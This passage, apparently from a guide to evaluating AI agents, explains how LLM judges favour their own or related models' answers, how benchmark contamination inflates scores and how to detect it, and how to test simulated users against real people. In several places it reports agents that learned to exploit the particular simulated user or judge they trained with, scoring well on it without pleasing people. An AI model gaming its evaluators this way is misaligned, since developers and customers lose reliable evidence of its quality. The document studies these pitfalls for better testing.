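Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used ratings from people. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models then rated the answers too. Slightly simplified, the equation that Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted to these ratings is:

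judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × people's score + self-preference (own answers only) + family preference (relatives' answers only)

The leniency allows for judges that give every answer a higher score than people do, and the slope allows for judges that use a narrower range of scores. Suppose a judge has no leniency, a slope of 0.8 and a self-preference of 0.25. If people give the judge's own answer and another answer 0.5 each, the judge will give its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

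When used as judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in the same family. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but large enough to decide a comparison between two models as close as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

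The method depends on how well people's ratings capture quality. If the ratings miss some real differences, the equation will count part of a judge's justified preference as bias. This is a real concern because the raters agreed only modestly after correcting for chance (0.28, where 1 is perfect). But the results stayed similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with those of unrelated models.

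### Judges that are only guessing

A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer. If it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, it could be favouring itself or guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, distinguished these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is only guessing, it should pick the substitute as often as its own answer.

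On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 54.1% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than a substitute. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own 30.6% of the time, 5.1 points less often than a substitute. Of the two, only Qwen showed any self-preference, and the 20-point gap is a much smaller effect than the 54.1% suggests.

Over 37,448 comparisons, this control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. On the two news collections that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had used, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was about 20 points less likely to choose an inferior summary of its own than one by another model. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so a bias towards GPT's writing may have contributed to the reversal. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, especially among the larger Qwen models.

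### Reading a table of judges and systems

Favouritism can also show up in a table of the scores each judge gave each system. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a table is easy to misread. In that study, judges from four model families chose between pairs of answers written by those families. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

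| Family | Its answers, judged by its own family | Other families' answers, same judge | Its answers, judged by the other three families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% |

The Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased toward their own family's answers. Comparing the first and last columns shows this, because the answers stay the same and only the judge changes. Qwen's and Yi's answers each scored 7.6 points higher with their own family's judge than with the others. The difference between the first two columns also depends on the quality of the answers. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so that comparison makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge look fair.

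The advantage was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7 across the four families. On a subset of answers that people had also compared, accounting for their verdicts did not reduce the advantage.

### Recognition, predictability and labels

A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a judge. In Awuni and colleagues' study, the typical probability was about 50% per piece for answers from the judge's own family and 25% for answers from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the statistical link between shared family and a favourable verdict by 61%. Predictability could therefore help explain why judges favour answers from their own family, even if they can't tell who wrote them. This doesn't prove that judges prefer an answer because it is predictable, since shared training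 could make a judge both predict a style and favour it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference without using the models' own writing. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. A simple program could tell which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. Yet self-preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. That fits the idea that familiar wording matters, because every model chose from the same sentences.

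Labels did bias the judge, which scored selections labelled as its own about 0.4 points higher than selections labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. If the agent introduces itself as Claude in a transcript, that could also act as a label, so developers should remove model names before a judge reads the transcript.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's writing. Companies often train a smaller model, the student, on answers written by a stronger one, the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, show that a judge related to the teacher tends to favour the student. They distinguish three relationships between teacher and judge:

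- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either because developers built it by further training the other or because they trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, called a student, on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so that the students would not already have tendencies from another teacher. Pairs of students then answered the questions in two public tests, and the teachers judged which answers were better.

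The preference leakage score compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins when the other student's teacher is. For each student, Li and colleagues average the two win rates and calculate the percentage by which the win rate under its own teacher exceeds that average. The score is the mean of the two students' percentages. If two equally good students each win 60% of the time with their own teacher as judge and 40% with the other's, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

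| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. The score detects only differences between the two judges, so GPT-4o and Llama may both be biased toward the same style even though their scores are near zero. Gemini was one of the teachers in every pair with a high score, so its preferences may simply differ from those of the other two.

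Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance: the judge's student is the teacher, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance: the judge's student is the teacher, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

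The preference was thus almost as strong after a second generation of training. It was much weaker within a model family, although the older judges, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, may also have been worse at detecting differences of any kind.

The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. A small program trained for the purpose identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove style or formatting cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to less than 10%. The score also rose steadily with the teacher's share of the training data, with no safe threshold.

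A company that has trained its chatbot on GPT's answers should not use a GPT model to judge whether that chatbot beats its rivals. The problem is harder to avoid with other companies' models, because developers rarely publish where their training data came from.

### Why the studies disagree

Dou and colleagues looked for self-preference before they chose a judge for SimulatorArena, and found none. Five models rated conversations in which people had used nine assistants for maths tutoring or writing. GPT-4o gave its own tutoring the highest average rating, but three of the other four judges also rated GPT-4o's tutoring highest. The people who had been tutored agreed, giving GPT-4o 8.41 out of 10 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.20, so GPT-4o's high rating of its own tutoring appears to have been deserved.

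That is good evidence against a large bias in these judges, but not against a small one. A judge can rank the right assistant first and still exaggerate its lead. Each assistant had only about 50 conversations per task, and people's ratings vary a lot, so an effect as small as the one in *Play Favorites*, roughly 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, could easily go unnoticed.

How much a judge favors its own answers also depends on the model. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges that scored answers to health questions against a list of criteria. Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own answers or those of other Llama models.

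The amount of bias also depends on the task. Pombal, Rei and Martins found comparatively little bias on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify than most. Preference leakage was likewise weakest on maths questions, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues mostly found more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries. Judging warmth or helpfulness in a conversation is more like judging answers to open-ended questions, so it is likely to be more biased than judging whether a chatbot gave the correct refund.

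Finally, the studies measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues test whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's. Some of the substitutes may have come from the judge's own family, and if so, their control would have removed family preference along with the guessing. Awuni and colleagues measure that family preference. Both studies can be right if a model has little special preference for its own text but some preference for text from its family.

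When choosing between models, the size of the bias matters only relative to the gap between them. Awuni and colleagues found that the average advantage they measured, 6.7 points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking. The two measures are not the same, but the comparison suggests that a related judge could easily determine which of two closely matched models wins, and would rarely change the result when the gap is large.

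### Choosing and checking a judge

A shop comparing a Claude agent with a GPT agent should let a program check whatever a program can, such as refunds and exchanges. For everything else, it should give the judge specific criteria, such as whether the agent mentioned the return deadline, instead of asking for a general impression.

The judge should come from a model family unrelated to either agent. If the shop knows that one of the agents was trained on another model's answers, that model's family is unsuitable too. Telling a related judge to be fair is not enough. When Li and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 judging models trained on its answers, its bias rose from 17.8 to 18.3 on their measure. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3.

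A second judge from another unrelated family guards against connections that the shop doesn't know about. If the judges compare answers in pairs, each should see every pair in both orders. Awuni and colleagues' judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. A judge choosing at random would do so half the time, and one with any steady preference between the answers would do so less often, so a rate above 50% means that the order itself is influencing the verdicts.

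People should then rate a sample of conversations from each agent. The shop should compare their ratings with the judges' separately for each agent. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a good overall match can hide a particular judge's biases. The shop can also have a Claude judge and a GPT judge score the conversations, just to see how much difference a related judge makes. These invented averages, on a ten-point scale, show how to read the results.

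| Who scored | Claude agent | GPT agent | Claude agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude judge | 8.6 | 8.0 | +0.6 |
| GPT judge | 7.2 | 7.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemini judge | 7.9 | 7.7 | +0.2 |
| Mistral judge | 8.1 | 7.9 | +0.2 |
| People | 7.0 | 6.8 | +0.2 |

The Claude and GPT judges each favour the agent related to them. The two unrelated judges and the people all put the Claude agent 0.2 points ahead, while the Claude judge puts it 0.6 points ahead and the GPT judge puts it slightly behind. The separate scores hide the GPT judge's favouritism because it is strict with both agents, and it gives the GPT agent a lower score than any other model does. Comparing the agents by the difference between their scores cancels out each judge's strictness.

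The shop should drop the two related judges from the final score. The Gemini and Mistral judges rank the agents in the same order as people do, but they rate both about a point too high, so the shop shouldn't quote their averages as customer ratings. It should also check that a lead of 0.2 is larger than chance would produce with the number of conversations it ran. If it isn't, the shop can choose the cheaper agent or collect more human ratings.

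## Checking for overlap with training data

Contamination is overlap between test material and a system's training data. It can inflate a score even when the test's author is neutral, the simulated user doesn't reveal the answer and the judge is unrelated to the system being tested. It differs from an answer leak in that the system already has the answer when the conversation begins. Contamination can cause ranking errors as well as level errors, because only the systems that trained on the material benefit.

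### How test material gets into training

The most direct way for a benchmark to enter training data is for developers to collect it along with other text from the web. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The Olmo team has since fixed the mistake.

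A newly generated test can also overlap with training data. A generator that has memorised a published question may reproduce it when a developer asks for a new one, and the system under test may have been trained on the same question.

Training data can still contain material related to a test after exact copies of the test questions are deleted. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, and text that other models produced. Any of these can help a model get the right answer.

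Developers train agents on conversations that a language model wrote. If the same model later writes the test, the agent has already trained on similar customers with similar problems, even if no test item appeared in its training data. An agent may also have trained in live conversations with the same simulated user that later tests it, and learned what works on that user in particular.

### Searching the training data

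Anyone who has the training data can search it for word sequences that also appear in the test. GPT-3's developers looked for shared sequences of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for shared strings of 50 characters. For example, a shop that keeps 10% of the price of opened goods might test its agent with this question: "I opened the kettle yesterday but have not used it. How much will I get back?" Ignoring punctuation, the question has 16 words, which form 12 sequences of five words.

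| Text in the training data | Shared five-word sequences | Same problem as the test? |
|---|---|---|
| "I opened the toaster yesterday but have not used it. How much will I get back?" | 8 of 12 | Yes |
| "I filed my tax return late. How much will I get back?" | 2 of 12 | No |
| "What refund is due on a kettle once a customer has taken it out of the box?" | 0 of 12 | Yes |

The last question requires the same rule as the test question, but the two don't share even two consecutive words. A more sensitive search would flag the harmless tax question and still miss the paraphrase.

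Embedding search can find paraphrases. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings usually have similar lists. The two kettle questions would probably have similar embeddings, but so would a question about the kettle's guarantee. A person or a language model therefore has to check whether the closest matches are paraphrases.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 GB of Olmo 3's training text this way, which took two days on eight high-end chips. They then had Gemini models look for "semantic duplicates" among the closest matches. A training item is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The table shows the percentage of these duplicates that various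 filters would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The Olmo team had filtered its data before the search, which may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch. These percentages could be higher on unfiltered text.

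The 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain than the result for MBPP. Each CodeForces problem had at least 100 matches to check, so even rare mistakes could affect many problems. If the checks wrongly accepted 1.4% of the matches, independently of one another, about 76% of problems would seem to have a duplicate even if none did. In a manual test, the first Gemini model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, and a stronger one then rechecked the matches it had accepted. For MBPP, about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far too many for such mistakes to explain.

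Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it. Spiesberger and colleagues stress that they found Olmo's duplicates only because its developers are unusually open. Other models may well have more duplicates, especially since developers now rephrase text to produce additional training data.

### How much contamination raises scores

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on the half used in training and to 87% on the other half. Rewritten versions of the stories raised accuracy about as much as exact copies did. Training on the most similar non-duplicate texts made almost no difference.

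They call this "shallow generalization", meaning that a model improves on a whole benchmark without improving on related ones. Their evidence that related benchmarks don't improve is weak in this case. Accuracy on TrueDetective, the related benchmark, stayed at about 28%, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing there before and after. Results also varied between benchmarks. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles gave no clear benefit. Rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy by 7 points on the half of MBPP the model hadn't practised and by 12 points on a separate programming benchmark, which looks more like real learning.

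The MuSR result matters for model-written conversations because, if training on some of a benchmark's problems raises scores on the rest, training on one generator's dialogues may raise scores on all the test conversations that generator writes.

In a further experiment with fewer duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on 10,000 examples, including four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models each scored 10 to 11 points higher on the 125 other problems than they did without the duplicates. The researchers estimate that four duplicates per 10,000 examples is the natural rate, but they based this on MBPP, whose simple exercises are common online, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

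Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, deliberately leaked test data in a study of systems that recommend films. They further trained Vicuna-7B, an older open model, on 10% of a collection of film ratings, including 10% of the test portion. They trained other copies on unrelated data on subjects such as music, news and sports equipment, or on a mixture, and then built several recommenders from each copy. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a recommender ranks a film the user liked above one the user didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

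| Recommender | No leak | Film ratings leaked | Unrelated data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | 0.704 | 0.880 | 0.523 | 0.622 |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.723 | 0.823 | 0.635 | 0.769 |
| BinLLM | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.623 | 0.782 |

TALLRec ranked last of the three recommenders without a leak and first with one, although all three used the same contaminated model. Equal exposure to leaked data therefore does not guarantee a fair ranking, because some systems make more use of what the model has memorised. With the mixture, TALLRec scored lower than it did without any leak, so a contaminated system does not always have a suspiciously high score.

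Zhang and colleagues also split BinLLM's results by whether the ratings had leaked. Its AUC rose by 29% on leaked ratings and by 2.6% on the rest, so most of the gain came from memory. But these figures don't fit the table well. If one test rating in ten had leaked, the overall AUC could be at most about 0.80, and the table lists 0.846. The leaked samples differed between experiments, which may explain part of the gap, but the direction of the effects is still more trustworthy than their size.

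### Checks that do not need the training data

A likelihood test relies on the fact that a model tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data. The tester compares a question's exact wording with several careful rewordings, and if the original is much more probable, the model has probably seen it. The test requires access to these probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold. It also misses questions that appeared in the training data only as paraphrases, because the model learned different words.

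Likelihood tests are especially unreliable for model-written questions. Awuni and colleagues' judges typically assigned a probability of 50% per token to answers from their own model family and 25% to other answers. A generator will likewise tend to assign high probability to its own questions, so the test may flag newly written questions as training data.

Tests of item order check whether a model trained on a whole benchmark file. Suppose a benchmark lists 500 questions in random order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the list in its published order and in 99 other random orders. If the model never trained on the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. This test also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it fails if the developer shuffled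 the questions before training. A positive result shows that the model trained on the file, but not how much this raised its score.

Some authors put a marker string, a long random code, in every benchmark file so that developers can find and delete the files before training. Anyone with access to the finished model can also give it the first half of the code and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, it trained on some page with the code, although that page may have discussed the benchmark without including the questions. A model that can't complete the code may still have trained on the questions, because people often copy them without it.

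A correct answer is weak evidence of memorisation because it may be easy to guess. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user's history consists of the first two *Star Wars* films. The clean model predicted *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The contaminated model correctly predicted *Return of the Jedi*, but most people would have guessed that too.

Testers only need to be able to run a model to compare its scores on published and fresh questions. The fresh questions have to be equally hard, which testers can check with models too old to have seen the published ones. Suppose a newer model scores 84% on the published questions and 70% on the fresh ones, while the older models average 66% and 64%. The fresh questions seem to be about two points harder, so contamination is a likely cause of the other 12 points of the newer model's drop.

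MuSR shows how this comparison can fail. Olmo 3 did as well on the half it had not practised as on the half it had, so new questions of the same kind would not have revealed the practice. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a different benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If a new model improves only on the original benchmark, its progress is suspect.

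### Agents that trained with the test's simulated user

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. This takes thousands of conversations, so they have the agent practise with a simulated user. If they then test the agent with the same simulated user, a high score may reflect how well the agent has adapted to that simulator instead of how well it meets people's needs.

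In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues tested this with three simulated callers for a flight-booking system (*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*). The simplest, the bigram model, based each reply only on what the system had just done. The most elaborate, the Pietquin model, also kept track of the caller's goal. The system practised 100,000 times with each caller, producing one strategy per caller. A strategy earned 25 points for obtaining each of four details, such as the destination, and another 25 for confirming it, and lost one point for each action the system took.

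The strategy learned with the bigram model scored 129.9 with that model, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-designed system, but only 62.9 with the Pietquin model. The system had learned to confirm a detail by mentioning it, as in "So you're flying to London", and then wait. The bigram model often replied to such remarks, but the Pietquin model rarely did, so the system wasted many turns. The strategies learned with the other two simulators, which were more realistic, did well with all three.

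Changing the simulated caller did not expose every fault. All three strategies began by asking for all four details at once, which real callers would find hard to answer. None of the simulators modelled this difficulty, so none penalised the strategies for it. Schatzmann and colleagues therefore also checked whether recorded calls went better when the system had behaved more like a learned strategy. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy and 0.16 for the bigram strategy, and the second could have been due to chance. Both correlations are weak, but this check does not depend on a simulator.

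The problem remains even though current simulated users write fluently. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Qwen assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulated user was a "role-player", a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was trained on people's messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The table gives average scores out of 100 from two judge models.

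| Simulated user in the test | Before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Newer WildChat simulator, never used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

When the role-player simulates the user, both kinds of training seem to add 20 points. In a test with real users, 283 people worked on a piece of writing and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the one trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58.1% of the time.

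The newer WildChat simulator separated the two trained assistants correctly, but it still gave the role-player's assistant a 12-point gain that people did not notice. The same judges had rewarded the assistants during training, so this assistant may have learned to produce responses that they score highly. A developer who changes the simulated user for the final test should therefore change the judge as well.

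*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes how this kind of overfitting develops during training. Its agents practised customer service with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer. One agent practised with a setting that made the customer's replies very predictable. Its scores remained high when DeepSeek also played the customer in the test. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the agent's scores on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. An agent that had practised with more varied replies did not show this decline.

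Even so, *LOGIGEN* reports its main results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. The best agent scored 79.5% on τ²-bench, nearly the same as the 80.0% listed for GPT-5, which was tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The agent had trained with the more varied replies, which probably limits the problem, but the two scores still aren't directly comparable. Another version scored 77.5% after training on 20,000 finished conversations in which DeepSeek models played both customer and agent. It never trained in live conversations with DeepSeek, but it had already been exposed to how DeepSeek writes as a customer.

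Other developers separate training from testing more carefully. *MUA-RL* used GPT-4o as the simulated user in training and GPT-4.1 in testing, though two models from the same company may behave similarly. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested their agents with nine simulated users not used in training. Agents trained with a simulator based on human conversations did better with all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5. Testing with nine new simulators gives stronger evidence than testing with one, although all nine could still share a fault, as the simulated callers did in 2005.

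Developers should compare agents' scores as well as how far those scores fall when the simulated user changes. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents that trained with a weak simulated user and whose scores fell less than other agents' when they moved from a strong simulated user to a weak one. In one set of tests, their scores fell less only because they had scored lower with the strong user.

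### When the human test has leaked

Developers often check a generated test by comparing it with one that people wrote. If some models were trained on the human-written test, the comparison is misleading. Yuan and colleagues suspected this had happened in their study of self-bias, because a few models did worse on nearly all the generated tests than on the human-written ones.

A leak can cause this even when the generated test is fair to every model. Suppose four models are equally good and each would score 60% on either test, but one has seen the human-written test and scores 80% on it. The average on that test is then 65%. Dividing each score by the average gives the contaminated model 1.23 and the other three 0.92. On the generated test, all four have a ratio of 1. The contaminated model therefore seems to have a disadvantage of 0.23 on the generated test, and the others an advantage of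 0.08.

These errors cancel out across the four models, because the ratios on any test average exactly 1. Leaks likewise cannot explain the average self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found, because the averages came from the same seven models they studied. The figures for individual models may still be wrong.

To confirm their suspicion that some models had already seen the test, Yuan and colleagues used ConStat, which predicts a model's score on one test from many models' scores on other tests. A model that does much better than predicted has probably seen the test. ConStat flagged QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model in both mathematics and language understanding, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding only. These four models were the ones that did worse on generated tests.

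The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predictions came from model-written tests, so both methods detect models that do better on the human-written test than on generated ones. Wrong labels in the generated tests could also produce that pattern. A strong mathematical model loses a point whenever it correctly disagrees with a wrong label, and QwQ-32B wrote the most accurate labels of the seven. A new, unpublished test written by humans could distinguish this explanation from overlap with training data.

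A leak also distorts correlations between tests. Developers often take a high correlation with a human-written test as proof that a generated test works. If a leak has inflated some models' scores on the human-written test, a perfectly accurate generated test would correlate less well with it than one that inflates the same models' scores.

Public chat logs carry a similar risk when they serve as a human reference set. Anyone can download WildChat and train a chatbot or a simulated user on it. Comparing that simulated user with WildChat conversations may then measure how well it has memorized them. Suh and colleagues reduced this risk by training their newer simulator on conversations from a different period with different assistants. They also tested the assistants on WildBench, whose 1,024 conversations the publishers of WildChat had kept out of the public release. On WildBench, the assistant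 trained with the WildChat simulator beat the original 68.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% in the study with people. The tasks differed, but WildBench may also favour an assistant trained with a simulator of the same website's users.

### Defences that hold up

Keeping the questions private protects against their being copied into training data. But every test of a hosted model sends the questions to its provider, so the shop should make sure the provider does not train on them. It should also keep some questions back for the final decision. Privacy does not help if the agent has already been trained on similar questions from the same generator.

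Questions about events after a model's training cannot be in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest using only data from after a model's release, but did not test this. However, a recent date doesn't make the problem new, since a customer who opened a kettle last week raises the same question as one who opened a kettle in 2020.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend tests that developers keep refreshing or that draw their items at random from a growing pool. A program that generates new test conversations should change the facts that determine the answer, such as the stock, the order or the shop's rules, as well as the wording. Training Olmo 3 on reworded MuSR stories prepared it for the originals as well as training it on exact copies did. Suppose the shop's policy in the new test is to keep 15% of the price of opened goods, so the correct refund on an opened $100 kettle is $85.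 An agent that offers $90 may be applying a 10% fee from its training data instead of the policy in the test.

If the shop trains its own agent, it should keep one simulated user and one judge for the final test, preferably from companies whose models played no part in training. It should not use their scores to choose between versions during development, because the agent would gradually become tailored to them.

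A shop that buys an agent usually can't find out which simulated users the agent was trained with, but it can test every candidate with at least two unrelated simulated users. Suppose agent A succeeds 80% of the time with a customer simulated by GPT and 68% with one simulated by Gemini, while agent B succeeds 76% and 74% of the time. If the Gemini customer were harder to serve, that would lower both agents' scores. A's extra drop of ten points suggests that it is especially suited to the GPT customer, either because it trained with that customer or because the two models are related. The shop should not use A's 80% score as a reason to choose it.

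## Testing a simulated user against human conversations

Two unrelated simulated users can agree with each other and still both be more patient than real customers, which only a comparison with people can reveal. The simplest check is whether a reader can tell simulated conversations from real ones. Other checks examine whether simulated users behave like real users, whether each one keeps the goals and requirements of the person it imitates, and how it reacts to a bad system. For a developer choosing between systems, the most direct check is whether simulated users rank the systems in the same order as people do.

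### Telling simulated conversations from real ones

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) show in *ConvApparel* that the result of this check depends heavily on the reader. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot. They also generated 3,549 conversations with three simulated shoppers built on Google's Gemini models. The "prompted" shopper had only instructions. The "example-based" shopper also received three similar human conversations before each message, and the "trained" shopper had further training on the human conversations.

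An ordinary Gemini model told human and simulated conversations apart 57% of the time, which is little better than guessing. After training on 80% of the conversations, it classified 99% of the rest correctly. Fooling a model without such training is therefore very weak evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

Failing the harder test may not matter much either, because a detector can rely on differences that don't affect the system under test. A simple program that only counted words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify most simulated shoppers. Some of these differences are irrelevant to the system's task. In Zhou and colleagues' prompt experiment, for example, the simulated customer used dashes far more often than people did, which could help a detector but doesn't make it any easier for the system to change a booking.

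A detector can also miss simulated users that differ from those it was trained on. When Meshi and colleagues trained a detector on the prompted shopper alone, it identified only 4% of the trained shopper's conversations as simulated.

People did poorly at a related task in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a November 2026 study by researchers at UCLA and the company Arena. Raters compared two simulated sessions, one with a planted fault, such as a user who approves broken work. They picked the faulty session 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They did no better than chance when the fault was that the user stated every requirement at the start.

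### Comparing groups of users

Some faults in simulated users show up only across many conversations, such as when a thousand customers in a row are polite. Liu and colleagues built a framework called realsim to find such faults. They selected about 1,000 real dialogues from two public collections, covering 16 subjects from cybersecurity to poetry, in which a person spent at least four turns on one task. A model summarised each task, and a simulated user then pursued it in a new conversation with GPT-4o mini.

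Liu and colleagues compared the real and simulated dialogues on eight dimensions:

- what the user asks for (intent)
- feedback on the chatbot's answers
- emotion
- personal details (identity)
- apparent knowledge
- length
- readability and vocabulary
- errors in grammar and spelling

For dimensions with categories, such as feedback, they used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the percentages. Suppose people praise the chatbot in 10% of their messages, complain in 5% and do neither in 85%, while a simulated user praises it in 40%, complains in 5% and does neither in 55%. The distance is (30 + 0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 30 points, so 30% of the simulated messages would have to change category for the percentages to match.

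Six of the seven simulated users were general-purpose models given either a generic persona ("a human user") or one tailored to the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes.

| Simulated user | Words per conversation (people: 150) | Distance: intent | Distance: feedback | Distance: personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM | 90 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
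| GPT-4o mini, tailored | 524 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored | 2,102 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 23.8 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, tailored | 412 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The general-purpose models wrote too much, revealed too much about themselves and gave too much praise. Most also made far fewer language errors than people. Liu and colleagues conclude that these simulated users cause too little friction, which could make a chatbot look better than it is. Tailored personas made all three models reveal even more personal details, presumably because they worked the personas into the conversation.

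Simulated users also asked for different things than people did. People applying for jobs mostly wanted the chatbot to write or edit something, such as a CV, while GPT-4o mini, playing the applicant, asked how to improve a CV. A test with that simulated user would measure how well the chatbot gives advice, although real applicants mostly want it to write or edit.

Similar averages can hide differences. GPT-4o mini with the generic persona averaged 7.01 turns per conversation, the same as people, but the lengths of individual conversations were distributed differently. Liu and colleagues also made every simulated user continue to at least the fourth turn and stop by the tenth, and those limits partly explain the matching average.

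Two groups of people will also differ a little, so Meshi and colleagues compared separate groups of human shoppers with each other. They found no statistically significant differences in behaviour. Their simulated shoppers differed significantly from people on most measures, though the example-based and trained ones behaved more like people than the prompted one did.

### Models trained to write as users

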